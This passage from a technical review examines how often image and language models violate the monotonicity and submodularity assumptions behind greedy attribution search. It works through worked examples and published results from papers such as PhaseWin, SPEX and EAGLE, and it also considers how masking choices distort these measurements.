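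Another way is to search for a subset that scores higher than the full image. Any such subset shows that the response is not monotone, so the share of images where the search finds one is a lower bound on the share with a non-monotone response. It is only a lower bound because the search can miss a subset and because a response can fall and recover without ever exceeding the full image's score.

Submodularity has a test of its own, which uses the gains dⱼ that greedy search obtains at each step j:

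1. The region picked at step j + 1 was already available at step j, when fewer regions were visible. If the response is submodular, its gain at that point was at least dⱼ₊₁.
2. Greedy search picked another region at step j because no available region had a gain above dⱼ.
3. Therefore dⱼ₊₁ ≤ dⱼ, so greedy gains never increase.

Gu and colleagues derive this for monotone submodular functions, but the argument does not use monotonicity. A single increase in the greedy gains disproves submodularity, but a response can fail to be submodular without one. In an invented example, an empty image scores 0, region a scores 0.60, and b and c score 0.10 each. Either pair that includes a scores 0.70, b and c together score 0.50, and the full image scores 0.80. Greedy search gains 0.60, 0.10 and 0.10, so the gains never increase. But with a hidden, b and c have a positive interaction of 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.10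 + 0 = 0.30, so the response is not submodular.

### PhaseWin's two curves

Gu and colleagues plot greedy-search insertion curves for two object detectors on one photograph. Grounding DINO's curve is roughly concave, with local violations where a step is larger than the one before. Florence-2's curve is strongly convex, so its steps tend to grow. Gu and colleagues conclude that the attribution score is not globally submodular.

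The test applies only if the plotted score is the one that greedy search maximised. In these experiments, greedy search maximises the two-sided score F, but the figure shows the insertion response G, so step 2 of the argument fails for G. In the three-region construction by Hama and colleagues, for example, greedy search on F raises G by 3, 0.5 and then 1. The last gain is larger than the one before it, even though G has diminishing returns throughout. Grounding DINO's local violations therefore do not disprove that G is submodular.

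Florence-2's curve is stronger evidence. It cannot be a curve of F, because a region adds the same amount to F whether it comes first or last. The last step of a greedy curve of F is therefore never larger than the first, which rules out a convex curve. As a curve of G, it does disprove submodularity if its last step is larger than its first, as on any strictly convex curve:

1. The last step is the gain of the last region when all the others are visible. If G is submodular, that region would gain at least as much in an empty image.
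2. Both of these gains are larger than the first step, which is the gain of the first region in an empty image. If G is submodular, the first region gains no more than that when all the others are visible.
3. The last region's two gains therefore have a larger sum than the first region's two gains. That sum is what a region adds to F in an empty image, so greedy search would have picked the last region first.

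These results come from one photograph, and the difference between the detectors may be due to how they were scored. In Visual Precision Search, Chen and colleagues multiplied confidence by box overlap for Grounding DINO but used overlap alone for Florence-2, which gives no confidence scores. If Gu and colleagues did the same, the convex curve may partly reflect a box that fits badly until most of the object is visible.

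On correctly detected objects in the MS COCO photographs, PhaseWin needed 21% as many model evaluations as greedy search for Grounding DINO and 86% as many for Florence-2. Gu and colleagues link the smaller saving to Florence-2's "weaker local submodularity". However, PhaseWin also ends a phase early when a recomputed gain is much smaller than expected. Redundancy would cause such a drop, so a high number of evaluations is not specific evidence of synergy.

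### When PhaseWin falls far behind greedy search

Gu and colleagues compared the insertion areas of the two searches in 27,000 classification cases, 9,000 for each of three models. Greedy search scored 4.1 points higher on average, where an area of 1 is 100 points. It scored more than ten points higher in 13.1% of the cases, and these accounted for 53.7% of its total advantage across the cases where it scored higher.

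| Model | Cases with a lead above ten points | Their share of greedy search's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 20.1% | 62.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 11.4% | 52.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.7% | 39.4% |

Gu and colleagues attribute the large leads to unstable gains, where a region's early gain is a poor guide to its later contribution. That would fit synergy, because PhaseWin can discard a region whose gain is small now but would have grown later. But 13.1% is not a violation rate, because the figures compare two algorithms and do not measure gains directly. PhaseWin can also fall behind because it accepts a slightly worse region early on, and both searches can do equally badly on an image with very unstable gains. Each misclassified image also counts as two cases, one for each target class.

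Gu and colleagues favour the explanation that the superpixels were too small and split noisy evidence into fragments. When they divided the three images with the largest leads into fewer regions, PhaseWin came close to greedy search. But these were the three most extreme of 27,000 cases, so almost any new division would probably have reduced the gap. Repeating the test on a random sample of the large leads would be more informative.

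### Sudden jumps and drops

In the LiMA paper, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 correctly classified images and three models to count the steps on insertion curves that changed the response by more than 0.5 in either direction. Such steps were more frequent in models with larger-scale pre-training or more capacity. With the ImageBind model, they then compared 1,000 correctly classified images with 1,000 misclassified ones, counting only drops of more than 0.5. These were more frequent in the misclassified images.

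Chen and colleagues warn that this is "not a formal test of synergy", because a single strong region can cause a large jump alone. A jump is also compatible with monotonicity, since a curve that never falls as it goes from near 0 to near 1 can include one jump above 0.5. A more confident model leaves more room for such a jump, so the higher count in larger models may partly reflect their confidence.

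Every drop is a negative marginal gain, so the second count does record severe violations of monotonicity, although only along one ranking per image. The comparison between correct and misclassified images is less clear. If the target was the true class, as in LiMA's other tests on misclassified images, the search raises a score that must end low on the full image. In those tests, ImageBind's confidence in the true class peaked at 0.76 on average but averaged at most 0.35 on the full images. The score for a correctly classified image usually ends high, so it has less room to fall from its peak.

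### When part of an image outscores the whole

Early evidence of this kind came from SMDL, in which Chen and colleagues searched 400 misclassified bird photographs for regions that raised the classifier's confidence in the true species. With each photograph divided into 100 patches, the highest confidence averaged 0.52. This average fell to 0.20 when the search could reveal at most a quarter of the image and to 0.41 when it could reveal at most half.

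Chen and colleagues do not report the model's confidence on the full images, but it cannot exceed the highest confidence reached with any ranking, since every ranking ends with the full image. HSIC's ranking had the lowest average peak, 0.25, so confidence on SMDL's best subsets was on average at least 0.27 higher than on the full images.

No subset can outscore the full image by more than 1, so the average lead of 0.27 means that at least 27% of the photographs have a subset that outscores the full image. LiMA later reached an average peak of 0.79 on the same benchmark with larger, meaningful segments, which raises that minimum to 54%.

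The same calculation works for the ImageNet tests by Gu and colleagues. The table gives the smallest share of photographs that must have a subset with a higher score than the full photograph:

| Model | Correct photographs, predicted class | Misclassified photographs, predicted class | Misclassified photographs, true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 6% | 20% | 42% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 12% | 23% | 29% |
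| ResNet-101 | 13% | 29% | 41% |

The actual shares are probably much higher, since they would equal these minimums only if every successful subset raised the score from 0 to 1. The bounds don't measure the share of individual gains that are negative, because a photograph counts if it has even one harmful region.

Misclassified photographs have higher bounds largely because their scores have more room to rise. For correctly classified photographs on CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search closed at least 68% of the gap between the full images' average score and 1. For misclassified photographs, it closed at least 65% of the gap when the target was the predicted class and at least 62% when it was the true class. By this measure, the table gives little evidence that misclassified photographs violate monotonicity more strongly.

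Finding these subsets requires an effective search method. On photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified, with the true class as the target, greedy search had an insertion area of 0.48, compared with 0.43 for PhaseWin and 0.20 for RISE. With at most half of the image revealed, greedy search reached an average confidence of 0.72, close to its overall peak of 0.74.

For object detectors, Chen and colleagues counted how often hiding part of the image corrected a failure. A correction required the right class, an overlap above 0.5 with the true box and a confidence above the detector's usual threshold. Visual Precision Search achieved these rates with Grounding DINO:

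| Dataset | Wrong class corrected | Missed object found |
|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 69.7% | 41.3% |
| LVIS, rare classes | 53.3% | 30.1% |

Gu and colleagues reprint the LVIS figure for wrong classes as 43.29%. This looks like a misprint of 53.29%, which is 81 of the 152 test cases, because no whole number of cases gives 43.29%.

Each correction shows that a detector can give the right answer on part of an image and the wrong one on the whole image, so its decision is not monotone. These rates cover only cases where the detector failed, and they depend on how the regions are ranked. On MS COCO, ranking regions with Grad-CAM corrected 38.4% of the wrong classes. PhaseWin found 44.4% of the missed objects on the same dataset, more than the exhaustive greedy search, so greedy search overlooks some corrections.

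The effect also occurs in correct detections. Applying the subtraction used for the classifiers to Grounding DINO's class confidence gives a bound of 10% on MS COCO and 14% on RefCOCO.

### Small sets of pixels that are enough

Researchers can test monotonicity by adding pixels to a smallest sufficient set, because a monotone decision would not change. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Shitole and colleagues used beam search to find small sets of regions that keep at least 90% of the model's confidence on the full image. This criterion has no upper limit, so it also accepts sets that give higher confidence than the full image.

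Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, search for the smallest set of pixels that gives a classifier's original class when a mask covers the rest. They state that image classifiers are not monotonic. In their example, a ResNet50 classifies a whole photograph as "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and a small set of its pixels alone gives the same class. Adding 10 more pixels to that set, or 20 according to their main text, changes the class to a young newt.

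A small change in scores can cause such a change of class, because the search removes pixels until the decision is about to change and so ends close to the boundary between classes. The winning score may also be very low. In a photograph of a washbasin, the model gives "washbasin" a confidence of only 0.04 on the smallest sufficient set, which is enough to rank first among many classes. The change of class also doesn't prove that the "ladybug" score fell, because the newt's score may have risen faster.

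The score also falls clearly in the washbasin photograph. Kelly and Chockler found a larger set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary for the class and gives it a confidence of 0.757, compared with 0.6 for the full photograph. They call the pixels that bring the confidence to that of the full image "adjustment pixels". Matching the full image's confidence took 82% of the photograph. In this case the adjustment pixels lower the confidence, even though the model also classifies them as a washbasin when given them alone. Regions that look like evidence for a class by themselves can therefore lower its score in context.

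These are individual examples, and the one large-scale figure that resembles a monotonicity rate comes from Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi's *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019). For each of six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, they trained a smooth mask to maximize VGG16's pre-softmax score for the true class, with everything outside the mask blurred. The best score rose with the visible area in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images.

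That result is compatible with frequent negative gains. It compares the best masks of different sizes, which need not contain one another, so it does not measure the effect of adding a particular region. It also covers only areas smaller than the smallest one that matches the full image's score, where the score still has to rise. The dog photograph would pass automatically, because the head alone outscores the full image and leaves no smaller set to compare. Fong and colleagues show a porcupine photograph in which the best 15% of the image scores higher than the whole.

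For the remaining 1.55% of images, either the model's response is not monotone or the search failed to find the best mask. If a response is monotone, the best score cannot fall as the area grows, provided that each larger area has an allowed mask that covers the smaller one.

### Recent vision-language models

For models that write text about images, the available bounds are lower. Gu and colleagues ran greedy search on 275 MS COCO photographs with two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, using the average probability of selected caption words as the response. The best subsets beat the full images by an average of at least 0.035 with the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.027 with the 7-billion-parameter model. Therefore, at least 3% of the photographs for the smaller model and 2% for the larger one must have a subset that outscores the full image.

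These low bounds do not show that the models are nearly monotone. A language model can predict many caption words from the preceding text, so hiding image regions may barely change their probabilities. Averaging over words can also conceal violations. If revealing a region raises one word's probability by 0.30 and lowers another's by 0.20, the average over the two words rises by 0.05.

*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) provides more recent but less direct evidence. It tests vision-language models on pictures that conflict with what the model expects, as a blue banana would. When a model had answered from expectation instead of from the picture, cropping the picture to the object changed the answer to match the picture in 13% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. A random crop did so in 2% to 16%. Removing the surroundings helped the model in these cases.

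With the same crop, 7% to 19% of the answers that had originally followed the picture no longer did. Overall, the share of answers that followed the picture changed by between −13.4 and +0.3 percentage points, with a statistically clear fall in seven of nine comparisons. The surroundings therefore helped more often than they hurt. These percentages describe changed answers in pictures chosen for conflict, and a crop can enlarge the object as well as hide its surroundings, so they are not rates of negative marginal gains.

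## How often do language models violate the assumptions?

Most measurements on language models are of interactions, some of which are large. On short question-answering prompts, an additive explanation accounted for only 38% of the variation in one model's response. There is less direct evidence of negative gains, although published scores again support some lower bounds.

### Revealing words, sentences and documents

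Experimenters can hide single words, sentences or whole documents in a prompt. With documents, a model's output can also change when the same documents appear in a different order. If the order stays fixed, the output depends only on which documents are visible.

When a model answers in free text, researchers usually keep its answer to the full prompt and measure how likely the model is to produce the same words when part of the prompt is hidden. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

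Consider a classifier that reads "The film was not good", with the first three words always visible. These scores are illustrative:

| Words revealed | Probability of "negative" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| not | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| good | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| not, good | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Revealing "good" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.40 when "not" is hidden and raises it by 0.25 when "not" is visible, so the response for "negative" is not monotone. It is not submodular either, because the interaction is positive (0.85 − 0.60 − 0.10 + 0.50 = +0.65). For "positive" the interaction is −0.65, so that response is submodular but still not monotone. The best additive fit explains 64% of the variation in either column.

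The sign of an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.10 with two sentences hidden, 0.30 with only one visible (whichever it is) and 0.60 with both. The interaction is +0.10 in probability (synergy) but −0.41 in log-probability (redundancy). Interaction results from studies that use different scales are therefore hard to compare. A negative gain stays negative on both scales, because the logarithm preserves order.

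### Early tests with shortened texts

Feng, Wallace and colleagues introduced input reduction in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). The procedure uses gradient-based estimates to choose unimportant words and removes them repeatedly for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They tested it on tasks with paired inputs, sentiment analysis and quiz questions. People were less accurate on the reduced texts than on the originals, even though the models' predictions had not changed. Feng and colleagues attribute the models' behaviour to overconfidence and oversensitivity to small changes in the input.

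Input reduction tests whether the model's prediction stays the same when words are removed, which can happen even if the model is monotone. In the example, removing "good" leaves the prediction at "negative" but lowers its probability from 0.85 to 0.60, which is consistent with monotonicity. We can conclude that a gain is negative only if the reduced text scores higher than the original.

The scores that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues proposed in *ERASER* (2019) can detect such cases. This benchmark contains seven datasets in which people marked the passages, called rationales, that support each label. For a single rationale R and the full text U, the scores are

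sufficiency = G(U) − G(R)

comprehensiveness = G(U) − G(U without R)

Sufficiency is negative when the rationale alone gets a higher score than the full text, so some of the remaining words must lower the score. Comprehensiveness is negative when hiding the rationale raises the score. Either result disproves monotonicity for that text, but positive values from other texts can cancel it out in a dataset average. If sufficiency is 0.10 for half of the texts and −0.10 for the other half, the average is zero.

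An average can still show that violations occurred if it is extreme enough, as in Zhou and Shah's beam-search results for a sentiment classifier. Their comprehensiveness score averages the drop in the predicted class's probability over all removal steps. If the response were monotone, no partial sentence could score below the empty text, so no drop could exceed the gap between the full and the empty text. If the classifier predicts each of the two classes for half of the sentences, the empty text gives the predicted class an average probability of 0.50, and the average gap is at most 0.50. Beam search reached a score of 0.740, so under this assumption some partial sentences must have scored below the empty text.

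Each sentence can contribute at most 1 to the excess of 0.24, so the response was not monotone for at least 24% of the sentences. This bound would be lower if the predictions were less balanced, but the response could be monotone for every sentence only if at least 74% of the predictions were for the same class.

### How much additive explanations miss

SPEX estimates interactions from the model's responses to thousands of masked versions of one text. It approximates the response with

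G(S) ≈ sum over groups T of (−1)^(number of hidden regions in T) × F(T)

Each term adds or subtracts a fixed amount, depending on whether an even or odd number of the group's regions are hidden. For a pair, F(T) is a quarter of the average interaction over all contexts. When masks are random, these terms are uncorrelated, so each accounts for its own share of the variation in the response.

A text of 1,000 words has too many groups to check one by one. SPEX relies on most terms being close to zero. It chooses its masks with an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication, then decodes the responses to find the large terms. On the longest reviews, with 1,024 to 2,047 words, it needed only about 82 terms on average.

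Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with additive explanations by measuring R², the share of variation explained, on 10,000 new random masks per text. The sentiment task used DistilBERT, a small classifier. The other two tasks, DROP and HotpotQA, used a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters. DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and HotpotQA requires combining facts from several articles.

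| Task and length | Additive fit | Fit with pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | not computed | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | not computed | 0.63 |

On the short HotpotQA prompts, the additive fit explains 38% of the variation. Including interactions between pairs of sentences raises this to 63%, groups of three to 77% and groups of four to 84%. Estimation error probably accounts for little of what the additive fit misses, because 15 sentences have only 32,768 possible masks and each fit used more than 16,000 samples. For long texts, some of the unexplained variation may come from having too few samples.

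SHAP did much worse than the additive fit in the table, with an R² of −1.09 on the short HotpotQA prompts. A negative value means that predicting the average score for every mask would have been more accurate. SHAP's scores must add up to the total change between the fully masked and the full text, but Kang and colleagues point out that this does not make them good at predicting the output for random masks.

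A low R² shows that the response is not additive, but it doesn't show which assumption fails. Suppose any one of ten sentences is enough to give a model the answer. The response never falls as sentences are added and has diminishing returns, so it meets both conditions for the greedy guarantee, yet the best additive fit explains only 1% of its variation over random masks. HotpotQA questions often need several sentences together, so synergy is likely, but the reported R² values don't distinguish it from redundancy.

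In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", hiding "never" switches the classifier's output from positive to negative. Additive methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although "fails" supports a positive reading only when "never" is visible. SPEX gives the pair a separate score.

### Interactions that build on smaller ones

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of model evaluations about tenfold. They trained gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to predict the model's responses to random masks, then extracted the interactions from the trees. Across four datasets, including an image-captioning task for CLIP, the explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than additive ones. For the two question-answering datasets, they listed Llama models with 8 billion parameters in the main text but one with 3 billion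 in the appendix.

The method works because when a group of inputs has a large interaction term in these models, its subgroups tend to have large terms too, as when the pairs within a group of three words do. Butler and colleagues tested this on 20 inputs from the sentiment and captioning tasks. They used terms that SPEX had found, so decision trees' preference for such patterns could not have produced the result. For each large term, they checked what share of the subgroups with one region removed were also among the largest. The average was above 80%.

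This result is better evidence against parity, where only the full group has a term, than evidence that greedy search will work. Greedy search starts from an empty text and needs single regions to show some gain before their group is complete, but the terms average over random contexts. For example, an AND of three words gets a perfect score on this test. Each word matters whenever the other two happen to be visible, so every word and every pair has a term as large as that of the full group. Yet adding only one or two of the words to an empty text changes nothing.

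Butler and colleagues also searched for the words or sentences whose removal changes the output most. Removals chosen by accounting for interactions changed the output over 20% more than those chosen with an additive fit. They measured the absolute change, which counts removing a harmful sentence as much as removing a helpful one, so the result does not show how often gains are negative.

### Positive and negative interactions

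*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares the interactions that different language models use to predict the same next word from the same prompt. It tests open models ranging from BERT to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on financial and Wikipedia texts. The paper splits the log-odds of the target word into AND terms, which count only when all their words are visible, and OR terms, which count when at least one is.

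A prompt typically yields 50 to 150 interactions, some of which raise the score while others lower it. In one example, "strong" and "spatial" together raise the log-odds of "variation" by 0.87. In another, an OR term for "fly" and "airspace" lowers the log-odds of "rules" by 0.53. Revealing either word first would therefore lower the score, unless other terms offset the drop.

Lou and colleagues measure how far positive and negative effects cancel with

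uncancelled share = |sum of all effects| / sum of the absolute effects

If the effects are 0.9, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.5, they sum to 0.2 and their absolute values sum to 2.4, so the uncancelled share is 0.2/2.4, or 8%. Interactions that appear in only one of two models cancel strongly, while those found in both mostly raise the score. Lou and colleagues conclude that the unshared interactions behave like noise.

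If every AND and OR effect were positive, the response would be monotone, because no term could fall when a word is added. Strong cancellation means that some effects are negative, so this argument doesn't apply, but it does not prove that any marginal gain is negative. One reason is that the split into terms is not unique. For two words, an AND plus an OR always equals the sum of two single-word effects, so the same response can have a negative AND term in one split and none in another. Lou and colleagues choose the split that leaves few large terms. Counting negative gains would require using the response itself rather than its terms.

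### Passages that distract from the answer

Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. If an irrelevant passage lowers the probability of the correct answer, it is a suppressive region. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure something slightly different. They give the model a question and one irrelevant passage and tell it to abstain if the passage does not contain the answer. They then define

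distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model abstains

The tests used 4,700 questions from four public datasets and seven models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Irrelevant passages that the search engine ranked higher were more distracting on average. Re-ranking the results with a second model made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant passage that the search engine wrongly ranks highly is also more likely to mislead the language model.

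Distracting passages are usually related to the question. One example for "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" gives the birth date of his son Robert. Amiraz and colleagues cite a finding by Cuconasu and colleagues that randomly chosen passages do not degrade answers, but related, irrelevant ones do. Other distracting passages describe a hypothetical situation, deny a wrong answer or present one only as a possibility.

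The distracting effect is not a marginal gain, because the test does not compare the model's responses with and without the passage. The test also measures only whether the model answers, and a model might ignore the instruction and answer correctly from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score only to rank passages for the same question.

They also report that passages with a higher distracting effect reduce accuracy more when the prompt includes a passage with the correct answer. This is closer to a negative gain, but accuracy measures only whether the answer is right. If the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.90 to 0.60, accuracy would not change as long as that answer remained the most likely one. Accuracy could also fall without any drop in the correct answer's probability, if a wrong answer became more likely than the correct one. Measuring the probability of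 the correct answer with and without the extra passage would give the gain directly.

Training can change how much a passage distracts a model. Amiraz and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on highly distracting passages answered up to 7.5% more accurately than models fine-tuned on ordinary search results. The rate of negative gains may therefore differ between versions of the same model.

Kang and colleagues describe a more direct case, in a variant of the trolley problem where the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model must judge whether "you should not pull the lever" is true. The last sentence before the question says that pulling the lever may cause physical strain, which is a further reason to answer "true". Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 runs with that sentence, and in 20.8% without it.

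The accuracy over repeated runs of one prompt estimates the probability of the correct answer, so the sentence has a marginal gain of about −0.09. If the second figure also comes from 1,000 runs, the difference is more than five standard errors. The sentence logically supports the correct answer but makes the model less likely to give it. GPT-4o mini also failed this puzzle, answering "false" 92.1% of the time. For that model, SPEX found a negative interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which Kang and colleagues interpreted as a sign of overfitting to the original puzzle.

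### Words that a model generates from an image

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies greedy search to models that write text about images. Its method, EAGLE, divides the image into as many as 64 superpixels and keeps the model's original text fixed. The response is the sum of the probabilities of chosen words, each given the words before it. EAGLE maximises the two-sided score of this response, up to a constant. Chen, Guo and colleagues say the objective encourages diminishing returns but "may not be strictly submodular". The objective can be submodular only if it is additive, by the theorem of Gu and colleagues.

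EAGLE's designers do not count negative gains, but they report the highest average word probability that each method reaches on MS COCO photographs. Subtracting the lowest of these figures from EAGLE's, as with the image classifiers, gives the smallest possible share of cases in which part of the image outscores the whole:

| Model | Whole caption | Image-sensitive tokens | Individual object words |
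|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 2.5% | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.7% | 4.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 3.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 9.9% |

The bounds for individual words are about three to five times as high as those for whole captions. This fits the expectation that averaging over many words hides violations, although the single-word test was also limited to photographs with boxes around the named objects. On MMVP, a set of visual questions, the bounds for whole answers are only 0.8% to 1.7%. According to the EAGLE paper, these answers depend more on reasoning and language patterns than on the image.

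They also warn against judging a word's dependence on the image by comparing its probability with the full image and with no image, because the probability "may first increase and then decrease" as regions appear. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.40 without the image, then 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 as three regions appear one by one. The difference between the first and last values is zero, although the image clearly affects the word. EAGLE instead sums the probability's height above its lowest value on the insertion curve, which gives 0.60 here.

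EAGLE's measure can also miss words that depend on the image, because it starts after the first region appears. A word that jumps from 0.10 to 0.90 with the first region and stays there gets a value of zero, as if it did not depend on the image. The "image-sensitive" tokens in the table are those whose scores change by more than 0.2 when the whole image is masked, a comparison that EAGLE warns against. That column can therefore omit words whose scores rise and then fall back.

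### Correcting wrong answers by hiding regions

The EAGLE experiments also cover wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. EAGLE ranks regions by their support for the correct answer, then hides the lowest-ranked ones step by step until the model's answer changes. With at most 10% of the regions hidden, it corrected about twice as many errors as the best earlier method on each of the three models tested. As with the object detectors, each correction shows that the model's decision is not monotone.

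LLaVA-1.5 answered that an image contained a snowboard when there was only a surfboard, and hiding the surfboard changed the answer to "no". This correction is less surprising than some others because a model may well answer "no" for an image with nothing recognisable in it. The probability of "no" can therefore start high and fall when misleading evidence appears.

A change from "no" to "yes" is stronger evidence that one region suppresses another, because the model has to find the object in the part of the image that remains. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon that lay partly under a fork, but recognised it once the head of the fork was hidden. Qwen2.5-VL similarly found a truck it had missed, but its new answer also mentioned "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo", apparently the mask.

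## Are the violations produced by the model or by the mask?

Qwen2.5-VL's output mentions a black shape in the photo, which suggests a general objection. Networks mostly train on complete inputs, so a half-masked input is unfamiliar, and the score may fall because of the mask rather than the region just revealed.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed how strongly a model can react to masking. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. With half of each photograph black, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Many predictions changed early in the masking, even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first.

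This bias can hide violations as well as create them. If black patches bias the model towards "crossword puzzle", they lower the "dog" score, and uncovering almost any region raises it. Suppose the fence lowers the "dog" score by 0.20, but a black patch in its place lowers it by 0.25. Revealing the fence then raises the score by 0.05, so the violation does not appear.

The edges of the mask can have the opposite effect. Suppose three regions lie in a row, their content has no effect on the score, and every border between a visible and a black region lowers the score by 0.10. Revealing the middle region first lowers the score by 0.20, and revealing each of the other two then raises it by 0.10. The response is non-monotone solely because of the mask.

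### A linear model on black, grey and white

Even a model without interactions can switch between monotone and non-monotone when the mask changes. Take two regions with brightness 0.8 and 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the score be

0.5 × brightness of a + 0.4 × brightness of b

| Mask | Score when fully masked | Gain of a | Gain of b | Score of the full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
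| Black (0) | 0.00 | +0.40 | +0.12 | 0.52 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.45 | +0.15 | −0.08 | 0.52 |
| White (1) | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.28 | 0.52 |

Each gain is the region's weight times the difference between its brightness and the mask's. Region b therefore has a positive gain with a black mask and a negative gain with a grey one, although the model and the photograph are the same. An experimenter could make any linear model of this kind monotone by using black to mask regions with positive weights and white to mask those with negative weights.

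When a model multiplies features, the choice of mask also changes how they interact. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses a function of the form (p − 2)(q − 3) at the input p = 3, q = 4. If masking sets p to 2 and q to 3, the function acts as an AND, with an output of 1 when both features are visible and 0 otherwise. If masking sets both to 1, the output is 2 with neither feature visible, −2 with only p, −1 with only q and 1 with both. Revealing p then lowers the output by 4 if p is revealed before q, and raises it by 2 if p is revealed after q.

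A mask can reverse the sign of an interaction. In the same function, hidden values of 4 for p and 3 for q change the interaction from +1 (synergy) to −1 (redundancy).

### The choice of mask can decide which explanation wins

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compared explanations of a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. Two of these explanations ranked pixels by Shapley value and differed only in how they hid pixels. One set the hidden pixels to zero, and the other used a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the original network's predictions from images with some pixels missing. An ideal surrogate would give the original network's average prediction over all plausible values of the missing pixels.

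They then tested both rankings on 100 digits, hiding pixels in three ways. The curves record the loss instead of the score, so a good explanation has a low insertion value and a high deletion value.

| How the test hides pixels | Zero-based ranking: insertion | Zero-based ranking: deletion | Surrogate-based ranking: insertion | Surrogate-based ranking: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.134 | 10.286 | 0.347 | 4.443 |
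| Surrogate | 0.100 | 0.466 | 0.014 | 3.151 |
| New model trained with missing pixels | 0.054 | 0.690 | 0.015 | 3.728 |

The zero-based ranking does better than the surrogate-based one when the test uses zeros, and worse when it uses the surrogate. The surrogate-based ranking also does better when tested with the new model, but that test isn't neutral because, as Covert and colleagues point out, it measures how much information the pixels carry, not how the original network uses them. Using zeros also has a drawback, since a pixel that is already black can never receive any importance. This includes the pixels in the empty gap at the top of a 4, which distinguishes it from a 9.

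Picard and colleagues found similar instability on a larger scale, using 11 masks and 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The deletion ranking of attribution methods depended heavily on the mask, while the insertion ranking was much more stable. They do not take this stability as a sign of reliability. They measured how unfamiliar a masked image was to the network by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from unfamiliar images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. An insertion test starts from a fully masked image, so it favours methods that quickly make the image look familiar again.

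A dip early in an insertion curve is easy to attribute to the mask, because most of the image is still hidden. That explanation is less plausible when hiding a small part of a full image changes the answer, as in the EAGLE corrections that hid at most 10% of the regions.

Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area does not remove the dependence on the mask. Blücher and colleagues proposed this difference as a more stable measure, but Picard and colleagues found it as unstable as the separate scores once they included masks that remove more information. Up to a constant, the difference equals the average of the two-sided score, so the mask also affects the quantity that greedy attribution tries to maximise.

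They also prove that the best attribution method for a linear model depends on the mask. When the mask replaces features with zeros, the best ranking sorts them by weight times input, as integrated gradients and RISE do in this case. When the mask adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, they conclude that the best ranking sorts by weight alone, highest first.

The best ranking does change, but the proof for noise has the wrong direction. The noise adds 0.5 to a hidden input on average, so hiding a feature with a positive weight raises the output. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1 and both inputs equal 1, so the full output is 3. Hiding the larger weight first gives average outputs of 4 and then 4.5, while hiding the smaller one first gives 3.5 and then 4.5. Lower is better for deletion, so the smallest weight should come first.

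### Training with masks

One response is to train the model on masked inputs so that they become familiar. Jain and colleagues retrained their models with half of the patches removed at random, and the retrained ResNet-50 kept its original predictions far longer as patches were removed. Retraining also made it possible to distinguish LIME's rankings from random ones. On the ordinary ResNet, removing the regions that LIME ranked highest changed predictions about as often as removing random regions, but after retraining it changed them clearly more often.

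The retrained network is a different model, so its violations need not match the original's. ROAR shares this drawback, in addition to its sign problem, and it measures accuracy over a whole data set rather than gains on a single image.

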